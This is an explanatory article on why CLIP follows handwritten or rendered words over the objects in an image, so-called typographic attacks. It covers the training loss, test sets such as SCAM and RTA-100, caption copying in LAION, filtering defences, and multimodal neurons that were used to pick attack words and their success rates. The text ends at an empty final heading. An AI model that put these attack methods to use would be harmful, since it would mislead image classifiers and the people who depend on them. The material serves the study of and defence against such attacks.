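# Why CLIP attends to written words, and how its reading separates from its recognition of objects

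## What CLIP computes and how a written word can change its answer

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a vision-language model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. It takes an image and a piece of text and computes a score for how well they match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its training on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Developers use CLIP and similar models to classify pictures, to search image collections, and as components of image generators and chat models. A well-known weakness of CLIP is that when a handwritten note sits beside an object, it often answers with the word on the note instead of the object's name.

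### Two encoders and a cosine

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding, and you can think of it as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. CLIP rescales every arrow to length one, so that only direction matters, and then takes the cosine of the angle between the image's arrow and the caption's. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image and its own caption get a higher cosine than mismatched pairs.

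That is enough to sort pictures into categories for which nobody has trained a classifier, a task called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per category. The text encoder embeds the captions, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the category whose caption has the highest cosine with the picture becomes the label. Radford and colleagues used "A photo of a {label}." as their default caption, because the text paired with an image in the training data is rarely a single word. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this template raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, and combining 80 templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model correctly labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test images without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

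CLIP can also turn the cosines into probabilities. It multiplies each by a scale factor *s* and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum. For an image embedding *x* and caption embeddings *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the probability of label *i* is

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s \cdot \cos(w_i, x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s \cdot \cos(w_j, x))}$$

CLIP learns *s* during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable. A factor that large can turn a small difference in cosine into a large difference in probability. Suppose CLIP has only two captions to choose from, and a picture of an apple with a note on it has a cosine of 0.24 with the caption for "apple" and 0.27 with the caption for "iPod". Multiplied by 100, these become 24 and 27. The odds in favour of "iPod" are then e²⁷ to e²⁴, which is e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, so CLIP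 would give "iPod" a probability of 95%.

A cosine of 0.24 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees and a cosine of 0.27 to about 74, so the picture's arrow is far from both captions and only slightly closer to one of them. Suppose the same apple without the note had the two scores reversed. The odds would then have been 20 to 1 for "apple", and the note would have had to move each cosine by only 0.03 to turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one.

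The probabilities also depend on the list of captions. If "iPod" isn't on the list, CLIP can't answer "iPod", whatever the note does to the embedding. This matters when comparing published error rates, because researchers give the model different lists.

### Inside the image encoder

Radford and colleagues built five image encoders as ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and three as vision transformers. The earliest studies of CLIP's response to written words used a convolutional model, but most later studies use vision transformers.

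A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Model names include the model size and patch width. ViT-B/16, for example, is a "base" size transformer with patches 16 pixels wide, so it divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches. The larger sizes, in increasing order, are L, H, g and bigG. The encoder then adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. A final linear transformation turns the class token's final state into the image embedding.

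Between input and output, the tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one MLP block. An attention head copies information between tokens, using weights that set how much it takes from each one. An MLP block is a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so the letters on a note can affect the embedding only if some set of heads carries information about them to the class token. CLIP's ResNets have comparable heads only in a single attention layer at the end, which pools the whole image. Findings about particular heads in a vision transformer therefore don't directly apply to the ResNets.

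Researchers study these internals with two basic tools. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier that is essentially a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the model's internal vectors. They train the probe without changing the model. If a probe can predict the written word from the class token at some layer, the token contains that information at that layer in an easily usable form, though the model may not use it.

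Ablation means switching off a component, for instance by replacing an attention head's output with zeros, and running the model again. If the answers change, the component affected them, which a probe can't establish.

### The apple and the iPod

Rendered text is text that appears in the image itself, as opposed to a caption, which goes to the text encoder. In a typographic attack, someone adds rendered text that names a wrong class, and the model predicts that class instead of the object's. According to the contribution notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford at OpenAI first observed that CLIP was learning to read and proposed such attacks as a line of research. Chelsea Voss then confirmed the effect with linear probes and in zero-shot classification.

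In the best-known demonstration from that work, the model correctly classifies a photograph of an apple, but changes its answer to the music player when a piece of paper on the apple reads "iPod". (*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) describes the same demonstration with "iPad" on the paper.) The text doesn't have to spell out the wrong label. OpenAI's announcement of the research gave the example of a dog that the model classifies as a piggy bank when the image includes the string "$$$". The announcement also compared the method with the adversarial patch, an earlier attack that also works on physical objects, and noted that a typographic attack requires only pen and paper.

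### Test sets and how to score them

A few striking photographs show that the error can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. Several groups have since assembled larger collections.

- **RTA-100** contains 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, attached to each object a tag with the name of a different object from the set, such as "pen" on a frisbee. They chose the colours and lettering at random and photographed from distances between 10 centimetres and 2 metres.
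- **Disentangling**, from the paper by Materzyńska and her co-authors, has 180 photographs of 20 objects with eight different attack words. Azuma and Matsui count 171 photographs and 19 categories, so more than one version seems to be in use.
- **PAINT** has 110 photographs of everyday objects with sticky notes. It comes from Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues' *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), and takes its name from the method in that paper.
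- **ImageNet-100 with added words** starts from ordinary photographs in 100 of ImageNet's categories. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, overlay a wrong class name at a random place in the image. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, instead had an image-editing model work the wrong name into 5,000 pictures as a neon sign, a street sign, a watermark or one of four other kinds of lettering.

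Object accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model labels with the true object, and the text confusion rate is the share that it labels with the written word. The two need not add up to 100%, because the model can also pick a third label. Both figures are useful because a model with low object accuracy may be following the note or may just be bad at recognising frisbees.

### SCAM

SCAM (Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models; Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the most varied of the photographic collections. It has 1,162 photographs, covering 660 different objects and 206 attack words. Nine people took the pictures with their own phones, indoors and outdoors. Each picture shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The paper also reports results for 99 models of the CLIP type.

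SCAM's chief merit is that every scene exists in three versions: the original, NoSCAM, which hides the writing under a patch of the note's own colour, and SynthSCAM, which puts the same word back in a computer font. The object and the note stay the same in all three, so a difference in accuracy comes from the writing. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at its higher input resolution chooses the object in 99.2% of the NoSCAM pictures, so a blank sticky note does almost no harm. It chooses the object in only 33.9% of the original SCAM pictures.

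SCAM's scoring is simpler than that of other test sets because Westerhoff and colleagues give the model only two labels, the object and the attack word. Guessing would yield 50%. The 33.9% means that the model chose the attack word about twice as often as the object. SCAM results aren't directly comparable with those from tests that use a full list of labels. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on the RTA-100 photographs, Azuma and Matsui report an object accuracy of 47.2% with the full list, while Westerhoff and colleagues report 51.4% with two labels and somewhat different caption templates.

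Across the 99 models, accuracy is on average 26 percentage points lower on SCAM than on NoSCAM. This probably understates the problem for the models people use, because the average includes 13 encoders from small and medium-sized training runs. The notes barely reduce these encoders' accuracy, but it is only 73% to 91% even without them. Excluding these encoders, the average drop is about 30 points. Larger notes reduce accuracy more than smaller ones.

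Computer lettering does more damage than handwriting, with an average loss of 36 points. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are a good stand-in for real ones, and for most pictures that's right. Among models with over 90% accuracy on NoSCAM, the two versions of a scene lead to the same outcome about 85% of the time. But on average, computer lettering succeeds where handwriting fails in 154 pictures, and the reverse happens in only 18. Error rates from overlaid text, as in some of the ImageNet-100 tests, are therefore likely to be somewhat higher than those a handwritten note would cause.

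Westerhoff and colleagues also tested chat models that take images, several of which use a CLIP encoder. The accuracy of LLaVA 1.6 with 13 billion parameters, which uses OpenAI's high-resolution ViT-L/14, dropped from 98.9% to 58.0%. The version with 34 billion parameters uses the same image encoder but still reached 84.9%, so a larger language model seems to make up for much of the encoder's weakness. GPT-4o lost less than three percentage points.

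### How large the effect is, and whether larger encoders are safer

Liu and colleagues provide convenient baselines for plain CLIP encoders with a full list of labels. They measured five vision transformers without the defence they propose. All five learned from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. Each cell in the table gives object accuracy first and the text confusion rate second, in per cent. The last row gives ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-100 with no words added.

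| Test set | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-g/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 56.3 / 30.8 | 54.6 / 39.0 | 53.4 / 42.0 | 50.3 / 45.8 | 61.0 / 32.5 |
| Disentangling | 52.2 / 44.4 | 51.7 / 47.8 | 46.1 / 53.3 | 58.3 / 41.1 | 48.3 / 51.1 |
| PAINT | 60.2 / 33.0 | 61.2 / 33.0 | 49.5 / 46.6 | 53.4 / 39.8 | 49.5 / 38.8 |
| ImageNet-100 with added words | 54.6 / 33.0 | 58.2 / 32.9 | 56.6 / 36.9 | 57.0 / 36.4 | 62.3 / 31.0 |
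| ImageNet-100, clean | 74.8 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 85.3 |

These encoders name the object correctly roughly half the time and name the written word roughly a third to a half of the time. The smaller test sets have too few photographs to show small differences in accuracy. With 110 photographs, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, compared with about three points for RTA-100.

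Larger encoders are more accurate on clean images, with accuracy rising from 74.8% to 85.3%, but they are not reliably more accurate under attack. On RTA-100, object accuracy falls from ViT-B/16 to ViT-g/14, then recovers with ViT-bigG/14. ViT-bigG/14's text confusion rate is still 32.5%, slightly above the 30.8% of ViT-B/16, the smallest model. ViT-bigG/14 makes fewer other mistakes, giving a label that is neither the object nor the word for about 6% of the RTA-100 photographs, compared with about 13% for ViT-B/16. As a result, the written word accounts for 83% of ViT-bigG/14's errors and 70% of ViT-B/16's.

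*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* had earlier found larger models to be more susceptible, whereas Westerhoff and colleagues see no noticeable correlation with size across their 99 models. Part of the disagreement may come from patch size, which tends to shrink as models grow. Among OpenAI's vision transformers, ViT-B/32 scores 60.8% on SCAM, ViT-B/16 scores 39.7% and the much larger ViT-L/14 scores 40.1%. The big drop is between two models of the same "base" size, whose patches are 32 and 16 pixels wide. Smaller patches plausibly preserve more of the letters' shapes. Patch size can't explain everything, though, because among the encoders trained on LAION-2B, the largest one, with 14-pixel patches, does slightly better (70.9%) than ViT-B/16 (69.2%).

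The training data make at least as much difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compare ten ViT-B/16 models trained by the same method on different image-caption pairs, and the models' accuracy on SCAM ranges from 68.4% to 91.8%. A model trained on CommonPool, a large unfiltered pool of web data, scores 88.7%. Another, trained only on the pairs in that pool to which OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had assigned a high cosine, scores 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the filter passes the older model's susceptibility on to the new one.

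## Why training on captions rewards reading

Nobody set out to teach CLIP to read, but its training loss rewards anything that helps tell a picture's caption from other captions. The words in a picture often help with this, so the image encoder learns to read them.

### The loss and its gradient

CLIP trains on batches of *N* image-caption pairs. For each image, the other *N* − 1 captions in the batch serve as wrong answers. Write *x*ᵢ for the embedding of image *i* and *w*ⱼ for the embedding of caption *j*. Both have length one, so their dot product is their cosine. The loss for image *i* is the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption:

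$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s \, x_i \cdot w_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s \, x_i \cdot w_j)}$$

Here *s* is the same scale factor as in zero-shot classification. The loss is zero when the right caption has probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. CLIP also computes the loss for matching each caption to its own image, and averages the two. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) describe the same kind of loss for two altered copies of one image. They split it into a term that draws matching embeddings together and a term that spreads all the embeddings out.

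Training moves *x*ᵢ a small step against the gradient of the loss. Differentiating gives the direction of that step:

$$-\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_i} = s\Big(w_i - \sum_{j} p_{ij} w_j\Big) = s\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}\,(w_i - w_j)$$

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that CLIP currently gives to caption *j* for image *i*. Every wrong caption contributes an arrow that points from it to the right caption, weighted by its probability. The image embedding therefore moves towards its own caption and away from the captions that CLIP confuses with it. A wrong caption with a probability of 0.3 has thirty times the weight of one with a probability of 0.01, and captions that CLIP has already ruled out have almost no effect. (Because CLIP rescales embeddings to length one, only the part of the step at right angles to *x*ᵢ changes anything.) The mirror-image loss adds a similar pull.

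Now take a direction *u* in the embedding space that stands for some feature of a caption, such as being about apples or containing the name "iPod". The part of the step that lies along *u* is

$$s\Big(w_i \cdot u - \sum_j p_{ij}\, w_j \cdot u\Big)$$

This is positive exactly when the right caption has more of the feature than the average competing caption. The formula has no term for how the encoder finds the feature in the picture, so the loss falls by the same amount whether the encoder uses the shape of an apple or the letters on a note. If all the competing captions have as much of the feature as the right one, the two terms cancel and using the feature does not lower the loss. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) makes the corresponding point about images: when a feature is the same in the right and wrong pairs, the encoder has to use other features to tell them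 apart.

### Fifteen bits

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a batch has 32,768 (2¹⁵) captions. Picking out one of them takes 15 bits of information, the equivalent of 15 yes-or-no questions that each halve the list. The picture shows a tin of coffee, and 256 of the captions are about coffee. Recognising the coffee cuts the list to those 256, a factor of 128 or 2⁷, which supplies 7 bits. Picking out one caption from the remaining 256 takes another 8 bits.

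An encoder that recognises coffee but can't tell one tin from another does best by giving each of the 256 captions a probability of 1/256. Its loss is then the natural logarithm of 256, about 5.5 nats or 8 bits, and getting better at recognising coffee won't reduce it. If the tin has a legible brand name that only one of the 256 captions mentions, reading the name supplies the missing 8 bits, and the loss can fall almost to zero. The tin's colour or the table under it might supply a few of those bits, but captions mention brand names more often than tables.

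Suppose instead that the brand name appears in only one of the 32,768 captions. Then the name alone supplies all 15 bits, and the encoder gains nothing for this pair from recognising coffee. So the loss can reward reading either in addition to recognising objects or instead of it.

### Planting a cue on purpose

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They assigned a number to each photograph in two standard collections of captioned photographs, pasted it across the top of the picture in handwritten digits, and added the same digits to the end of the picture's captions. Then they fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and measured how well it matched pictures with captions.

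With the numbers present, the fine-tuned model made no mistakes. Without them, it did worse than CLIP had before fine-tuning, so it had lost some of its ability to match scenes with descriptions. A smaller model trained from scratch scored zero without the numbers and had apparently learned nothing else. Two control experiments are consistent with the gradient. CLIP's performance didn't drop when only the pictures or only the captions carried numbers, and it didn't change when every pair carried the same number. The damage grew with the number of bits in the planted cue.

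These numbers are a much better cue than ordinary lettering, because they appear in every picture, are never wrong and identify a single photograph. Ordinary captions repeat only some of the text in some of the images. The experiment shows that the loss can make an encoder read text and neglect the rest of the image, but not how far this happened in CLIP.

Chen and colleagues had found the same trade-off without captions. They overlaid handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs and trained an encoder to match altered copies of the same picture. As they increased the number of distinct digit images, a linear probe got better at recognising the digits and much worse at recognising the objects. A classifier trained on the same pictures with ImageNet's labels lost hardly any accuracy. Those labels name the object regardless of the digit, so the digit doesn't help predict them. In a related test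 with two digits on one canvas, enlarging one from 20 to 80 pixels reduced accuracy on the other from 97.8% to 39.9%, although there was room for both.

### Copied captions or labelled things

Two accounts describe how CLIP's training data reward reading. On the copying account, people write captions that repeat the text in the image. A book's web page, for example, shows the cover and gives the title as the caption, so the encoder can match the two by reading the title. On the labelling account, which *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* proposes as a hypothesis, text tends to appear with the thing it names. Cans of peas have "peas" written on them, so the word becomes a sign of peas, as a pod would be.

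The accounts make different predictions. If copying is what matters, then

- an encoder should learn little reading from pictures with text if the captions don't repeat it,
- book covers and posters should teach reading even though they show no matching object, and
- the encoder should be able to read words that name nothing visible.

If labelling is what matters, words that commonly appear on or beside their objects should have the strongest effect. An encoder should also learn from a can marked "peas" when the caption says only "tinned vegetables". *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* also reports that CLIP can match pictures of random letter strings to the same strings as captions. This favours copying, since no object ever stood next to those strings. But the two accounts overlap a good deal, because the caption of a photograph of peas usually contains the word "peas",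 which may also be printed on the can.

### How much of the text do captions repeat?

The main measurements concern LAION, the source of training data for many later CLIP models. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-recognition model over nearly two billion LAION images and compared the words it found with the captions. The model found text in 54.6% of the images, and in 61% of those, the caption contained at least one of the words exactly. (The paper's introduction puts this at over 90%, but its own counts give 61%.) Across the whole collection, 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30.5% after allowing for misspellings and recognition errors.

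The collection's makers used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to discard pairs with a low cosine, and that model already gave high scores to captions that repeat text in the image, so the collection isn't a neutral sample of the web. When Lin and colleagues painted over the words that an image shared with its caption, the average cosine fell to 0.299, compared with 0.334 when they painted over random areas of similar size. The difference of 0.035 is slightly larger than the shift that reversed CLIP's answer in the apple example. They also examined CC12M, which was assembled using rules and without CLIP. In that collection, 37.1% of images contained text and 6.2% of caption words appeared in the image. Copying is therefore common even without a CLIP filter, though the filter probably adds to it.

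Nobody outside OpenAI can run this count for the company's own models. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) notes that OpenAI didn't publicly release the 400 million training pairs. The LAION figures describe the data behind CLIP's successors, so they are only a guide to the data behind the original.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, looked at far fewer pairs but judged them by eye. They sorted 500 LAION pairs by what connected the image with the caption:

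| What the image contains | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Visible content that matches the caption, no text | 46.7% |
| Visible content that matches, unrelated text | 9.8% |
| Visible content and text that both match | 19.1% |
| Only text that matches | 20.7% |
| Nothing that matches | 3.7% |

With 500 pairs, a share of about 20% has a margin of error of three or four points. Roughly half of the matching text comes from images such as book covers, where reading is the only way to find the caption. The labelling account doesn't cover these images. The 19.1% of pairs with both kinds of match are consistent with either account.

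### Training on selected pairs

Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models from scratch on selected parts of LAION. With 12 million pairs and a ResNet-50 image encoder, accuracy on ImageNet was 36.0% for a random selection, 40.9% for images without text, and 12.9% for images that all contained text. So a CLIP model trained only on images with text is much worse at recognising objects.

Text in the images seems to cause little of this damage. In a smaller experiment with 3 million pairs, a model trained on images that all contained text, but whose captions repeated none of it, reached 19.3% accuracy, close to the 20.4% for a random selection. When at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in its image, accuracy dropped to 3.1%. The loss of object recognition is therefore associated with captions that copy text from the image, as the bits example would suggest.

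Another experiment comes closest to deciding between the two accounts. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a related model that can also write captions and answer questions, on similar selections of 3 million pairs, then fine-tuned it on TextVQA, a set of questions about the text in photographs. BLIP scored 13.7% after training on images without text, 14.0% after training on images with text that the captions never repeated, and 19.3% when the captions took at least 30% of their words from the image. Text in the training images barely improved BLIP's score unless the captions repeated it. This is good evidence for copying, but the selection without overlap also excludes the can of peas whose caption says "peas". The experiment therefore rules out only the can of peas with a caption in other words as an important source of reading.

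Among the selections with copied text, however, Lin and colleagues found that a higher overlap didn't make CLIP better at matching pictures of words with the words themselves. They suspect this is because captions made up entirely of copied text tend to be short.

They also built a larger model as a possible remedy, training it on 107 million LAION pairs after removing every image with detected text. It reached 52.6% on ImageNet, against 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which was trained on nearly four times as many pairs. To measure reading, they rendered single words on plain backgrounds and averaged the cosine similarity between each image and a caption containing the same word. The average was 0.163 for their model and 0.317 for OpenAI's. A model trained on 128 million unfiltered web pairs scored 0.268 but reached only 17.6% on ImageNet, so it had apparently learned to read before it could recognise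 most objects. The reading scores are raw cosines with no comparison to wrong words, and typical cosines can vary between models, so small gaps in these scores mean little.

### Filtering by what remains without the text

Removing every image with text also removes many useful pictures of objects. Maini and colleagues proposed a more selective filter, T-MARS, which finds the text in each image, covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and uses an existing CLIP model to compare the result with the caption. It discards the half of the image-caption pairs with the lowest cosine similarity. Training then uses the original images from the remaining pairs, with their text intact.

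On the 500 pairs they had sorted by hand, the filter removed 95 of the 103 images in which only the text matched the caption. It also removed 50 of the 96 images with both kinds of match and 76 of the 234 without any text. Even so, filtering improved the resulting models. When applied to a set of 64 million LAION pairs, it raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5% with the same amount of computation. Discarding all images whose text overlapped with the caption raised accuracy to 29.1%.

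To find out why, Maini and colleagues started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet pictures and added one type of pair at a time. Pairs in which only the text in the picture matched the caption lowered accuracy about as much as pairs with the wrong caption. Pictures of the captioned object raised accuracy by similar amounts whether they had matching text, unrelated text or none. In Bleeker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the planted numbers made the model ignore everything else, probably because every pair carried a number, whereas Maini and colleagues' original 180,000 pictures had no added text and could only be matched by their content.

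Neither 2023 study ran typographic attacks, so they don't show how much their filters would protect a model against them. The SCAM results offer indirect evidence, since the model trained on pairs that had passed a CLIP filter was easier to mislead than the one trained on the unfiltered pool. This is consistent with the filter favoring captions that repeat words in the image, although Westerhoff and colleagues didn't measure that repetition.

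### Encoders that learn to read without captions

If encoders could learn to read only from copied captions, an encoder trained without captions shouldn't be able to read. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained such encoders on two billion web images. Their main method, DINOv2, trains an encoder to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image. For comparison, they trained CLIP models of the same sizes on the same images with captions.

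This kind of encoder has no matching text encoder, so Fan and colleagues tested reading through a language model. They connected each image encoder, kept fixed, to Llama-3 8B, trained the combination to answer questions about images, and scored it on four tests involving text and charts. They also used another model to select the images that contained any text (50.3% of the collection) and those with charts, tables or documents (1.3%). All the encoders in the table have about two billion parameters and were trained on two billion examples, with images repeated when a selection had fewer than that.

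| Encoder and training images | Average of four tests | ChartQA | OCRBench | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 |
| No captions, all images | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 |
| No captions, images with text | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 |
| No captions, charts and documents | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 |

When trained on the same images, CLIP scored 36.1 and an encoder trained without captions scored 26.8. Training the caption-free encoder on images containing text closed most of the gap, and training it on charts and documents put it ahead of CLIP. Much of that lead came from ChartQA, where training on charts is an obvious advantage. CLIP still did better on OCRBench, a more direct test of text recognition. Fan and colleagues also didn't train a CLIP model on the text-rich images, which might have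 improved its scores too. Still, an encoder clearly doesn't need captions to preserve the shapes of letters well enough for another model to read them. A larger caption-free encoder, with seven billion parameters, also caught up with CLIP on these tests after training on eight billion unselected images.

As with captions, this training probably rewards attention to text, because lettering visible in two views of a poster helps to identify them as views of the same poster. The language model matched the letter shapes to words, which it learned to do only when Fan and colleagues trained it on questions and answers.

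### Being able to read and letting the word decide

An encoder can read if its output contains enough information to identify the rendered text. Whether the word decides the label also depends on how far the word moves the embedding compared with the object. Fan and colleagues' encoders can read, but there are no caption embeddings to compare their output with, so a word on a note can't select a label until someone adds a classifier or a language model. GPT-4o can read too, yet the notes in SCAM hardly affected it. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* used a linear projection to suppress much of the reading in finished CLIP embeddings while keeping much of the object recognition.

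A CLIP model that reads better isn't necessarily easier to mislead with written words. On Lin and colleagues' single-word test, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION scored 0.368, while OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 0.317. But on SCAM, which compared ViT-B/16 models, OpenAI's model followed the note about twice as often as the one trained on LAION-2B. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models in the two tests differ in patch size and the first test is rough.

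Caption training gives written words a great deal of influence for two reasons. First, the caption "iPod" has a single embedding, whether the picture shows the device or only its name, so training pulls both kinds of picture towards the same point. Second, text in the training images is usually a good guide to the caption. In Maini and colleagues' sample, it matched the caption in 39.8% of all pairs and was unrelated in 9.8%, so an encoder that relied on the text would have been right about four times out of five. The same would hold for a medical encoder trained on X-rays whose written marks correlate with the diagnosis.

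The unrelated text should train the encoder to rely less on written words, but the gradient limits this effect. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a photo agency's name across it and the caption "my dog on the beach". If the encoder moves the embedding towards the agency's name, the loss rises mainly to the extent that another caption in the batch mentions the agency. If none does, the loss rises little, and training does little to correct the mistake. In a typographic attack, the misleading word is on the list of labels, so a competing caption, usually missing in training, is always present.

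## Neurons that respond to both a thing and its name

During training, the embeddings of a picture of an iPod and a picture of the word "iPod" both move towards the same caption embedding. Goh and colleagues searched the image encoder for single neurons that respond to both. They mainly studied the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50. This layer comes just before the attention layer that pools the image. Each neuron in it is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image. The filter's output is called the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

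### What counts as a multimodal neuron

A multimodal neuron, as Goh and colleagues use the term, responds to the same subject in photographs, in drawings and in images of its name. All three are pictures, and the text encoder plays no part. (*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) uses the term differently, for neurons in a language model that respond to image features and add related words to its output.)

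A letter detector responds to strings regardless of what they refer to. RN50x4 has one for "-ing" that generally fires more strongly the fewer letters you would have to change to get that ending, and it works across different font sizes and on rotated text. An object detector responds to the thing but not to its name. In Goh and colleagues' example, neuron 483 of Inception v1, an older image classifier, fires for photographs of faces but not significantly for drawn faces or text.

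Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's multimodal neurons with cells in the human brain. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported that a cell recorded with electrodes in an epilepsy patient's brain responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. This similarity doesn't show that brains and CLIP produce such responses in the same way. Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neuron", which neuroscientists have used for such brain cells, because it might encourage people to read too much into the artificial neurons. They prefer to think of each neuron as responding to a topic, meaning a subject and whatever tends to come up with it.

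Researchers found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined. They also found similar features in an earlier version that learned to predict captions word by word instead of matching them to images, so these neurons don't seem to depend on the contrastive loss.

### Finding out what excites a neuron

Goh and colleagues combined several methods:

- **Optimised images.** A program computes how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, changes the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats this many times. The result is an artificial picture of what excites the neuron, known as a feature visualization.
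- **Dataset examples.** They ran a large collection of images through the model and looked at those with the highest activation.
- **Rendered words.** They turned English words into images and noted which ones excited the neuron most.

Optimised images work badly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture, because the program tends to blend the kinds into nonsense or show only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore steered it towards one theme, or facet, at a time, such as faces, text, logos or indoor scenes. They collected images of the theme and trained a linear probe on a lower layer to tell them from ordinary images. Write *g*(*x*) for the activations of that lower layer when the image is *x*, *f* for the computation from there to the neuron, and *w* for the probe's weights. The program then maximises

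$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The first term is the neuron's activation. In the second, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists, which weights each lower-level activation by how strongly the neuron depends on it. The probe then gives more weight to contributions typical of the theme. A simpler formula that rewarded signs of the theme whether or not they affected the neuron produced much worse pictures.

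A text facet will contain something like text because the program was pushed to produce it, so it can't show how strongly a neuron responds to text in practice. The dataset examples and rendered words are better evidence of that.

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers couldn't make sense of the remaining 6%. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%.

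### Spider-Man, Donald Trump and money

Neuron 244 in RN50x4 fires for spiders and for photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. It also fires for comics, spider-themed icons and images of the word "spider". The match between thing and name is somewhat loose, since the neuron responds to both an animal and a fictional character named after it.

The most closely measured example is a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every model. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelled them by hand. Of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, more than 90% were related to Trump. The neuron also fires for his political slogans and, more weakly, for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. The top images alone would not have shown this gradual decline from Trump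 to his associates.

Neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks, a string of dollar signs, and the words "price" and "cheap". None of these strings is the name of a piggy bank, so the neuron seems to respond to the broader theme of money rather than just to an object and its name.

### Attacks chosen with the help of neurons

Goh and colleagues used such neurons to choose some of the words for their typographic attacks. They found attacks for "piggy bank", "waste container" and "Siamese cat" by inspecting neurons that were sensitive to text. They found others, including "pizza", "rifle" and "iPod", by trying short names from ImageNet's list of classes.

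To measure success, the researchers wrote the chosen text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, using the same positions and style for every image. A linear probe on RN50x4 then assigned each image to one of ImageNet's classes. An attack succeeded if the probe chose the target class with the text but not without it. Without the text, the probe labeled 74.2% of the images correctly.

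| Target class | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 7% of the pixels. These rates are for words that Goh and colleagues had picked because they seemed to work, so a random class name would probably do worse. In one example, CLIP assigned a probability of 17.5% to "Chihuahua" for a photograph of a chihuahua. With "pizza" written across the photograph, it assigned 83.7% to "pizza" and 1.5% to "Chihuahua".

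Text in an image could raise the score for a class through only a few neurons. Goh and colleagues trained a simplified probe that used an average of three neurons per class, and the right class was still among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images. If dollar signs excite the finance neuron, and that neuron adds to the probe's score for "piggy bank", then dollar signs in an image raise that score.

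But they don't report ablating neuron 1330 and repeating the attack, which would show how much of the effect depends on that neuron. In their closest test, they artificially raised the activation of a neuron linked to an emotion while the model processed a blank image, and the score for the matching emotion word went up. This shows that such neurons can influence the answer, but it gives only indirect support to their statement that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons.

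### Colour words in the wrong ink

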